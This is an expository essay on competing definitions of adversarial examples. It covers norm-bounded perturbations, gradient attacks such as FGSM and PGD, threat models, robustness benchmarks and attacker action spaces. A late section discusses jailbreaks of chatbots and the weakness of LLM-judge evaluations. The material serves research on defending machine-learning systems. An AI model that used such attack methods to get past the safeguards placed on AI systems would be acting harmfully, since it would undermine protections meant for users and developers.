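# Defining adversarial examples: small bounded perturbations, attacker intent and train-test mismatch

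## What adversarial examples are and what the competing definitions say

An adversarial example is an input that leads a machine learning model to a wrong answer, usually because someone designed it to. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to see, and an image classifier labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Other researchers have built malicious files that evade detectors and audio that gives voice assistants commands people can't make out.

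Researchers disagree about what makes the panda picture an adversarial example. It could be that the change was so small, or that somebody designed the picture to cause the error. Or the picture may be just another image unlike those the classifier was trained on. The answer affects what a defence has to achieve and whether the problem belongs to computer security.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "panda", and a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels on many labelled examples, called the training data. The developers then measure the classifier's accuracy on the test data, a second set of labelled examples not used in training.

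That measurement assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generates every example in both sets and generates each one independently of the others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the security of machine learning (Goodfellow, 2018), starts from this assumption. If it also holds in use, a classifier that scores 98% on the test data will be right about 98% of the time. An attacker can break both parts of the assumption. Attackers can submit inputs that the original process would hardly ever produce, and once they find one mistake, they can submit it repeatedly so that the classifier is wrong every time. The assumption can also fail without an attacker, such as when people point their phones at things from angles and in settings that a curated dataset leaves out. The resulting difference between the data a model was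 trained on and the data it is used on is called train-test mismatch, or distribution shift.

### Measuring a change and searching for the worst one

Suppose an image has only three pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Somebody raises the first by 0.03, leaves the second alone and lowers the third by 0.04. The change is the vector (0.03, 0, −0.04), and the lp norms are a family of ways to measure its size. The l0 norm counts the values that changed, which gives 2. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling the change does not double the count.) The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.07. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², or 0.05. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, 0.04.

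A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, measured by a chosen norm. With ε = 0.045, the altered image above is inside the l-infinity ball around the original but outside the l2 ball. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to 0.045" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

With these pieces the norm-bounded definition can take an exact form. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and δ for the change. Write L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker's problem is then to

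maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the constraint more generally, as a set of allowed changes, and used the l-infinity ball in their experiments. If the search finds an input that the model misclassifies, that input is a norm-bounded adversarial example.

The formula keeps the label y fixed while the input changes, so it assumes that no input inside the ball truly belongs to another class. This assumption limits how large ε can be. The formula also allows δ to be zero, so an unaltered test image that the model misclassifies meets the formal condition unless the definition requires the model to classify x correctly. Many authors state this requirement in words, even if they leave it out of the formula.

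The search itself usually relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value rose a little. During training, developers compute slopes with respect to the parameters and move the parameters downhill. Attackers hold the parameters still, compute slopes with respect to the pixels and move the pixels uphill. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It raises every pixel with a positive slope by exactly ε and lowers every pixel with a negative slope by exactly ε:

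δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The step changes no pixel by more than ε, so the result stays inside the l-infinity ball. A linear model shows most clearly why such a small change can do so much harm. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so if there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, the step shifts the total by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, changing one pixel shifts the total by about 0.01, while changing all of them, each in its most harmful direction, shifts it by 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one step with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%.

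A single step follows the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes as the image changes, so projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step lands outside the ball, the procedure moves the image to the nearest point inside it, which for the l-infinity norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. (The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.) The search could get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is low. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images. The searches ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal loss, and the team conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. They granted that a few isolated higher maxima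 might exist, and their evidence covers only what gradient methods find.

The ball and the loss don't specify who the attacker is, so researchers also write down a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), gives a full version. The attacker may want to get past a detector, make a service useless for its legitimate users or extract private information, and may need one particular wrong label or accept any. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, to black-box, where the attacker lacks the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the answers. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing about the system. Someone attacking a malware detector must at least know whether it examines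 a program's code or its behaviour, because padding a file with instructions that never run will not affect a detector that watches what the program does. Capability covers whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with later inputs, and what alterations the task permits. For example, an attacker who alters malware to avoid detection must keep it working.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, focus mainly on the action space, the set of inputs the attacker can submit. Under the strictest limits, attackers receive an input they did not choose and may alter it only in ways that no person could detect. Other action spaces allow larger changes, and the loosest lets attackers submit anything they like. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match falls between these extremes, since they can crop the picture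 or film it off a television screen as long as the audience can still enjoy the fight. A norm ball is an action space close to the strict end.

### From spam filters to a disputed term

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone used the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. A few well-chosen word changes could get an email past these filters and leave it readable. Spammers were doing much the same by hand, misspelling words that occur mostly in spam and adding words that occur mostly in legitimate mail.

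The early mathematical attacks worked on linear filters and a limited range of others. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) extended them in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* to any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, including neural networks. Their attack starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient towards a "legitimate" verdict, staying within a maximum distance of the start. If a step goes too far, the algorithm projects the sample back onto the boundary of the allowed region. Later image attacks have the same basic structure, but here the distance represented the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. Biggio and colleagues raised the limit step by step to test a detector of malicious PDF files against stronger attackers. They also added a term that pulls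 the sample towards regions full of legitimate examples, because a classifier's score means little in regions where it had no training data.

Later in 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that the newest image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change, in l2 distance, that would move an image into a class they had chosen. Their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow, a co-author, says he coined while helping to write it. He suggests that the finding drew so much attention because machine learning had begun to match people on several benchmark tasks around 2013. Before then, he says, mistakes were so common that an input that caused one was of little interest.

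A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as dataset examples with small but intentionally worst-case changes, to which a model responds with a confident wrong answer. That description includes smallness, intent and error, but some of these dropped out of definitions over the next few years. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016; current version dated 11 February 2017) still required that the input be modified "very slightly" with the intention of causing a misclassification, but not that the misclassification occur. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a blog post by Goodfellow and five co-authors dated 24 February 2017, also left out the small change. It defines adversarial examples as "inputs to machine learning models" that "an attacker has intentionally designed to ...".

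Within two weeks, Goodfellow put his name to two definitions that differ on whether the size of the perturbation matters. He prefers the later one, partly because, in his view, usage of the term had changed since 2013. Gilmer and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, also adopted it, but noted that much of the recent literature defined an adversarial example as a restricted, often small, change to an input that the model handles correctly. Both texts acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted.

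The narrower usage has lasted. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) formalise the search for an adversarial example as the constrained maximisation given above, name l-infinity, l2 and l0 as the common constraints, and test their classifiers with the one-step and many-step gradient attacks. In words, they define adversarial examples as imperceptible changes that flip a model's prediction, without mentioning an attacker. This definition does not quite fit their experiments. One headline result is that their best model keeps about 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.20, which allows a pixel to change by a fifth of the usual range from black to white, and a person would see that. *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, divides the subject similarly. It covers adversarial robustness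 from threat models through robust optimisation (the framework behind the formula of Mądry and colleagues) to certified defences, and has a separate chapter on data that merely differs from the training data. Zhao remarks that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural shift does not imply. Two works are a small sample, but Khan and colleagues present the formula as background that needs no argument, which suggests that the usage is settled.

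### Four properties that usage runs together

Much of the dispute comes from treating four separate properties as one: the change is small, somebody found it with gradients, somebody intended the error, and the model erred. Each can occur without the others, but the panda picture has all four, as do many inputs in published experiments. This makes it easy to measure one property and draw conclusions about another.

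Small changes are often made without gradients or any intent to cause a mistake. When a phone saves a photograph at slightly lower quality, every pixel shifts by a hundredth or less, and the classifier still returns the correct label. Gradients can also be used to make large changes that aren't meant to cause a mistake. An engineer with a dim, blurry picture of a panda could use them to lower the loss, changing every pixel heavily until the classifier is more confident of "panda" than it was. Intent can also be present without gradients or a small change, as when a spammer rewrites a whole message by hand and the filter still blocks it.

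If adversarial examples are defined by intent, whether an input counts as one depends partly on how it was produced. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag and gave the picture to an advanced vision model, which returned the single tag "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example, although it is not an altered version of another image, because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the identical picture to show someone at home, the model would have made the same error, but the picture would not be an adversarial example under this definition. Supporters of the competing definitions disagree about whether this dependence on an input's history is a strength or a defect.

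Published results also show that an input can have some of these properties without the others. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked inputs generated during training, a defence known as adversarial training, its error rate on gradient-made attacks with the same ε fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model therefore correctly classified more than four fifths of those inputs, although they were norm-limited, gradient-made and hostile in purpose. If the definition required error, these inputs would not be adversarial examples, and the "error rate on adversarial examples" would always be 100%. The attack of Biggio and colleagues uses the gradient to search within a maximum distance set by the experimenter, so a gradient-made input need not be close to the original. Spammers who guess at harmless-looking words may change very little and succeed without computing a gradient.

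Of these four properties, the norm-bounded definition requires only a small change and an error. It doesn't require intent or gradients, so a random nudge that stays inside the ball and causes a mistake qualifies. The 2017 definition requires only intent. Neither definition contains the other, since the random nudge meets only the norm-bounded one, while the apple photograph and the spammer's failed rewrite meet only the 2017 one.

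Researchers hold four positions on these differences. On the norm-bounded view, an adversarial example is a misclassified input within a stated small distance of an input with a known label. On the attacker-designed view, it is any input that somebody made or chose in order to cause a mistake, however far it is from other inputs. Some researchers regard both kinds as instances of models failing on data unlike their training data, and would study them together with errors caused by fog, blur or an odd camera angle. Others hold that an accidental failure is not a security matter, whatever it has in common with one caused by an attacker.

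## The case for small, norm-bounded perturbations

Goodfellow prefers the attacker-designed definition, but in his 2018 lecture he also gives a reason for testing classifiers inside a norm ball. Counting a classifier's mistakes requires knowing the correct answer for every input. People have already labelled the images in a dataset, but attackers can submit any grid of pixels, and having people judge every new image is slow and expensive when one test of one model can produce ten thousand of them.

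### Labels for images that nobody has labelled

His solution is to copy labels to nearby points, which he calls propagating labels. If a photograph shows a frog, an image that differs from it only slightly also shows a frog. A program can then generate attacked images and measure the classifier's error rate against the copied labels, without a human judge. The test becomes a game in which the attacker may add any change of size up to ε to a clean test image, and the defender has to return the original label.

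Goodfellow calls this a toy game and the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He values it for basic research because its rules are clear and defenders find it very hard to win, but he does not think it represents a current security problem. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacked images and usually wins. The game is unsolved when the defender must commit to a model before the attacker searches for that model's particular weaknesses.

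By this reasoning, ε is meant to keep the inherited label correct, and he wants it to be as large as that allows. He would test classifiers on every possible image if he could label them all. He says it is a common misconception that the change has to be small so that nobody notices it.

It also gives a way to compare norms. A useful norm puts images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. To test this on MNIST's handwritten digits, he looked for the closest pair of different digits under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then measured the distance between a 4 and a still-readable copy with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

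| Norm | Closest pair of different digits | A 4 and its noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 63 | 784 |
| l1 | 19.9 | 116.0 |
| l2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| l-infinity | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Under the l0, l1 and l2 norms, the noisy copy is further from its original than some digits are from a digit of another class. The closest such pair in l2 distance is a 4 and a 9. An l2 ball of radius 4.8 around that 4 would contain the 9, so a classifier that called the 9 a 9 would be scored as wrong in the game. Only the l-infinity norm places the noisy copy closer to its original than any digit is to a digit of another class. As long as ε stays below 0.38, half the smallest l-infinity distance between digits of different classes, no image can lie within ε of two digits with different labels. Turning a 4 into a 9 means drawing a new stroke, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The l-infinity norm rules this out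 by limiting the change to each pixel, whereas the other norms let the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation in the stroke.

Evenly spread noise favours the l-infinity norm, and Goodfellow grants that l0 and l1 can do better in other cases. He mostly advises against l2. He also limits the recommendation to recognising objects in images. For malware, he would change the code in ways that preserve what the program does and give the new version the same label as the original. He had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also work on images that are hard to label, but by 2018 none had.

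### Claims that an experiment can refute

Norm balls also make it possible to show that a defence has failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, starts from the principle that an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. "This model keeps 70% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.03" meets that standard, because a good search could find changes within the limit that push accuracy below 70%. "This model is robust" doesn't specify which attacks count. Its developers could dismiss any successful attack afterwards, or, if every attack counts, anyone could refute the claim by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog or by flipping bits in the model's stored parameters.

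They derive a rule for attackers from this. If developers claim that their defence withstands l2 changes of up to 1.5, anyone who claims to have broken it must find misclassified inputs within that distance. Showing that l-infinity changes of less than 0.1 fool the model is useful research, since it suggests that the defence may have limited practical value, but it does not refute the developers' claim. Defining adversarial examples as attacker-designed inputs sets no such limit, so people who use that definition have to specify one in the threat model.

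With a boundary in place, robustness becomes a number. Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to define it. Write f for the model, D for the chosen distance and E for the average over labelled examples (x, y). The expected worst-case loss is

E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ].

This is the attacker's maximum from the previous section, averaged over the examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate under attack. One minus this rate is the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball.

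The mean minimum distance needs no ε:

E [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ in A ].

Here A is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker, such as all inputs the model mislabels, or only those it assigns to a class the attacker chose. The experimenter finds the input in A nearest to each image and averages the distances.

The mean distance to the nearest misclassified input and robust accuracy at a fixed ε can rank models differently. Suppose that the nearest misclassified inputs to three test images are at l-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08 for one model, and at 0.035 in all three cases for another. The first model has the larger mean distance, 0.04 against 0.035, but at ε = 0.031 its robust accuracy is one third, while the second model's is 100%.

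For a large network, researchers usually can't calculate the average or worst-case performance within the ball exactly. A few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average, but the worst case might be anywhere in the ball, so researchers run attacks and report what they find. Any misclassified input that the attack misses makes the model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues say that other researchers quickly found faults in the evaluations of most proposed defences. One frequent cause is gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though the misclassified inputs are still there. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to design attacks against the specific defence and to assume that the attacker knows how it works.

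A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a particular input, the model gives the same answer everywhere in the ball, so the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill. In the linear model from the previous section, for example, no allowed change can shift the total by more than 7.84. If the model answers "panda" whenever the total is above zero and an image scores 9, every image in the ball scores at least 1.16, so the answer is always "panda". The largest possible shift is much harder to calculate for a neural network, so a certification method may prove an upper limit on it instead. Some images then get no certificate even though no attack on them would succeed.

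The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only for the norm and ε in the proof. Critics consider this restriction serious. The guarantee also does not show that the model's answer is right. A model can give the same wrong answer throughout the ball, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that the model classifies correctly.

### Reasons to look for the worst case

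Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying defences, one of which is that somebody may attack the system. For example, a spammer wants a filter to pass an email, and an advertiser wants an ad-blocker to mistake an advertisement for ordinary content. Carlini and colleagues are less sure about the often-repeated example of altered road signs, because real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

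Another reason is to find rare failures. Suppose a vision system fails under one in a billion of the random conditions it could meet. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, and an even chance would take about 700 million. A deliberate search for failures may find it quickly. On this argument, if a powerful search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that random events won't cause a failure either. However, a search confined to a norm ball supports this conclusion only for random changes that stay inside the ball.

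The last reason is to compare machines with people. On some image tasks, classifiers are more accurate than people on ordinary test images, yet small changes to the images can make them no better than random guessing. This suggests that classifiers reach their answers in a fundamentally different way from people. However, according to the guide, people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have only a short time to look.

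Only the first of these reasons requires an actual attacker. In the other two, the attack is a way of measuring, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would want to cause the error. This helps explain why the norm-bounded definition can leave out intent.

Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, similarly distinguishes research problems from threat models. A research problem is worth studying if solving it would teach researchers something, while a threat model has to describe what somebody might really do. Olsson thinks that machine learning experts usually know the difference, but that people in the media and in policy often miss it. The panda labelled as a gibbon is a good research problem and a poor threat model, since it's hard to see who would gain from the mistake. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini likewise does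 not consider it a real threat when a classifier mistakes a cat for guacamole, but he thinks the mistake points to something fundamental about how easily machine learning models can fail.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits do not match real-world threats, but they think a model that fails against perturbations within those limits will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

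### Where the benchmark stands

The best-known version of the game uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, and limits the attacker to an l-infinity distance of 8/255. Computers commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks submitted models by their robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

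When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard, this category had 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024. The best one correctly classified 75.28% of the attacked images and 93.6% of the unaltered ones. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) had reached 75.28% by modifying an already trained model that held the previous record of 73.71%. Wherever one of the model's internal values was close to its average, the method replaced it with the average. This removed small variations that attackers could exploit and hardly affected accuracy on clean images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came close with a different type of network, reporting 74.97% in its own AutoAttack tests.

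Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model. The average gap over all 98 models is about 12 points, or 7.6 when they are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Under attack, however, the robust models are more accurate. Li (2019), in the course notes *Lecture 9*, reports that nearly every CIFAR-10 test image has a misclassified neighbour within 2/255 if the model has no defence. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the most robust model would have the higher overall accuracy once attackers had altered about 7% of the inputs.

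Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who set the 73.71% record, investigated why scores remain so low. They used adversarial training on models of various sizes, with different amounts and qualities of computer-generated training images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For training images of perfect quality, it takes the form

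L = A/N^α + B/M^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, M is the number of training images, and the other symbols (apart from the loss L) are constants estimated from the experiments. As the model and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fit implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power a developer used. Even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team equates to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

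To find out where the remaining errors come from, they looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, tried to classify each one. If people also recognised the 7,371 images that the model got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one confident human, gave the original label. 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human judges made the same mistake as the model. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable.

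So the inherited label was probably wrong for about 7% of the test images. Excluding those images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three human judges, all of whom worked on the project. The figures also depend on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so another model would produce a different set of invalid images. But the gap between the model and the human judges is about 17 points with or without the invalid images, so faulty labels do not explain why the model does worse than people.

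### Is the choice of norm and ε arbitrary?

The invalid images add weight to an old objection that nothing justifies the particular norm or the particular ε. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers regularly set p to 1, 2 or infinity without examining the alternatives. Researchers also often choose ε arbitrarily, they add, and typically justify it by looking at examples. In the paper's experiments, which varied p between 1 and 2, values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and making changes that vary smoothly across the image, both of which influence how noticeable an attack is. A more basic problem, which Li raises, is that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a small rotation, but the ℓp distance between the two pictures can be very large. The ball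 therefore leaves out many harmless changes, and the results on CIFAR-10 show that it can also include changes that make the original label wrong.

Li nevertheless defends research on norm-bounded robustness as a reasonable first step. Ideally, a robust classifier would withstand every change that preserves an image's meaning, but probably nobody can define that set of changes, and there may not even be a correct definition. Small changes under an lp norm arguably all preserve the meaning, so a truly robust classifier would at least have to withstand them, and existing classifiers don't. This argument assumes only that these small changes preserve meaning, not that they include every change that does.

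Comparing defences requires even less, because researchers only have to use the same limit, not show that it is the correct one. The label argument also lets them check whether ε serves its purpose, as the study with human judges did. By that standard, 8/255 is too large for some images and probably smaller than it could be for others, so a single value for a whole dataset is a compromise. Carlini and colleagues say that the distance and the limit should depend on the task. For example, if the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, counting the changed values with l0 makes more sense than limiting the largest change.

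The findings of Duhme and colleagues matter most for papers that justify their norm by saying that people can't see the changes. They matter less for the label argument, which depends on whether the input still belongs to the same class, even if the change is visible. Both replies support using norm-bounded changes as a test, which someone who prefers the attacker-designed definition can accept, but neither gives a reason to reserve the term "adversarial example" for inputs inside the ball.

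### Language models and the unsolved toy problem

Much research on attacks has since moved from image classifiers to large language models, which power chatbots. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this shift has made progress harder to achieve and to recognise. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the reply is harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers also rarely limit what the attacker may type, because any text might lead to a harmful reply. Without further rules, asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence would count as a successful attack, although it reveals no new weakness.

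Searching for attacks is harder too. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot adjust it gradually along a gradient as with pixel values. In 2025, people writing prompts by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. Results are also harder to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and some of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that used the same judge to filter its replies would automatically get a perfect safety score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

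Robustness to norm-bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Rando and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and conclude that if researchers can't make progress on limited, formal problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They don't want everyone to return to image classifiers, because they also see value in showing that a chatbot can cause clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define harm precisely. But they want authors to say whether a paper studies a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding, and they recommend well-defined problems like the norm ball for scientific understanding.

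They also report views that weaken the inference from images to chatbots. Some researchers think the new problems are harder because the field has finally turned to real security. Others think resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, may be conceptually simpler than classifying attacked images. The model has to avoid one kind of behaviour in every context, they argue, whereas a classifier must be able to give any of its labels, depending on the image. If that is right, the poor results on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence about language models than Rando and colleagues suggest. Their point about measurement doesn't depend on which problem is harder. Anyone with the two models can check whether robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, while a claim that a chatbot has become safer depends on who judges its replies.

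## The case for defining them by the attacker's intent

Researchers who define adversarial examples as inputs an attacker designed give up the easy measurements that a norm ball allows. They do so because they want the term to cover anything a real attacker might submit, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255 of an existing photograph.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow stresses that under the 2017 wording an adversarial example need not be a small change to anything, that a mistake is judged against correct behaviour rather than human perception, and that an attempt to cause a mistake counts as an adversarial example even if the model answers correctly.

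His photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which the vision model tagged only as "material", shows why he drops the requirement that the change be small. The photograph has no clean original from which to measure a distance. When he blurred it, the model tagged it as "still life photography", so the model could classify this general kind of picture, and he attributes the earlier failure to the bag. OpenAI's 2017 post used less unusual examples, including the panda and a printed picture of a washing machine that a classifier labelled a safe.

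The apple example also shows that a label is mistaken if it doesn't match what is actually in the picture, whatever people think they see. Goodfellow's family could tell that the bag held fruit, and "apple" was their best guess. Goodfellow knew what was in the bag, so the right answer did not depend on their guess. In object recognition, he says, human labels may be the best available approximation to the truth, but people fall for optical illusions too, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool than a person. The tag "material" is less clearly a mistake, since the picture does show a material. It is wrong only if the task is to name the main object.

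For a longer discussion he refers to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote. He and his co-authors point out that a program for recognising prime numbers should give the mathematically correct answer, whatever a hurried person would say. They add that if "adversarial" meant "different from human judgement", nobody could make an adversarial example for a human. The same would follow if the change had to be imperceptible, because a change that alters a person's answer has altered what that person perceives.

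The researchers wanted a definition that allowed adversarial examples to fool people, because they were testing whether this happens. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They had altered some of the pictures to fool ten image classifiers at once, changing pixel values by up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. The changes were visible, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the right animal. In one condition, neither answer was correct. A picture might show an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed classifiers towards "dog", and the researchers checked whether it also pushed people towards "dog". Alterations that worked across many models did influence what people chose.

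To score the answers, Elsayed and colleagues needed a correct label for every altered picture. They concede that it is philosophically difficult to say what the true class is when a picture no longer shows a real scene, so they used the label that people had given the original. In practice, "correct behaviour" meant the judgement of people who had enough time, together with the assumption that a small change preserves that judgement, which is the same rule used to copy labels inside a norm ball.

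Counting failed attempts as adversarial examples keeps the "error rate on adversarial examples" meaningful. It also means that whether an input is adversarial does not depend on the model. If a spammer sends one message to two filters and only one blocks it, the message is an adversarial example for both.

### Five limits on the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues adopt the 2017 definition because they think the important feature of an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it. The example itself need not be special in any way. The definition doesn't specify which inputs an adversary can supply, so they describe five action spaces, from strictest to loosest.

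| Action space | Starting point | Limit on the attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random example from the ordinary data | No person can detect any change | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random example from the ordinary data | The content survives: a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person | Pirated boxing match |
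| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | Voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Image spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone |

They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to offer at least one convincing scenario for it, and they describe their own scenarios as sketches.

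A pirate streaming a boxing match has to show that particular match, but he succeeds if the classifier gives it any label except "copyrighted", and the viewers are on his side. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a particular person must similarly keep the victim recognisable, but the people who see the pictures neither help him nor try to stop him.

In the voice assistant scenario, a television advertisement or voicemail contains a hidden command to unlock a door or buy something. The sound has to seem harmless only if somebody is in the room and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Attackers who don't mind a spoken confirmation would hardly mind a strange noise, so their attack would be unconstrained. Gilmer and colleagues also imagine a group whose faces are on a list of people banned from an area. The guards don't know the faces but watch for odd behaviour. Any member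 of the group may try any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, this attack would be unconstrained too.

Email spammers sometimes put their advertisement in an image, which they draw from scratch to get past the filter. There is no original image, so its distance from an original can't be measured. Malware authors can change anything in a program as long as it still works, and human perception may play no part. In another scenario, a troll wants to get an objectionable picture onto a social media site and doesn't care which one. Unlike the harasser, the troll can try thousands of pictures and keep the one that passes.

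A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone protected by face recognition can hold any physical object in front of the camera. Gilmer and colleagues treat the restriction to physical objects as a separate limit that can apply to any of the five action spaces.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, meaning a change that nobody could detect. By July 2018 they had found no compelling case. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, since they can deny what they did or repeat it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can make a visible one or start from a different picture, so they don't need invisibility even when they prefer it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a realistic case may still emerge.

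This result counts against papers that present small perturbations as a security threat because people can't see them, but not against Goodfellow's label argument for the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on defences that used norm-bounded rules, many of them with security as the stated reason.

### Altering a stop sign or knocking it over

In the best-known security scenario for small changes, which OpenAI warned about in its post, attackers use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a "yield" sign. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether somebody who wanted cars to crash at a junction would choose this method.

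Subtly altering a stop sign takes considerable effort and expertise. The alteration has to work in changing light and from different angles and distances, and it may fail if the attacker designed it using a different model from the car's. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any direction. Gilmer and colleagues put its success rate at 100%. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. Even the altered stop signs that researchers had built and photographed by then were far from subtle.

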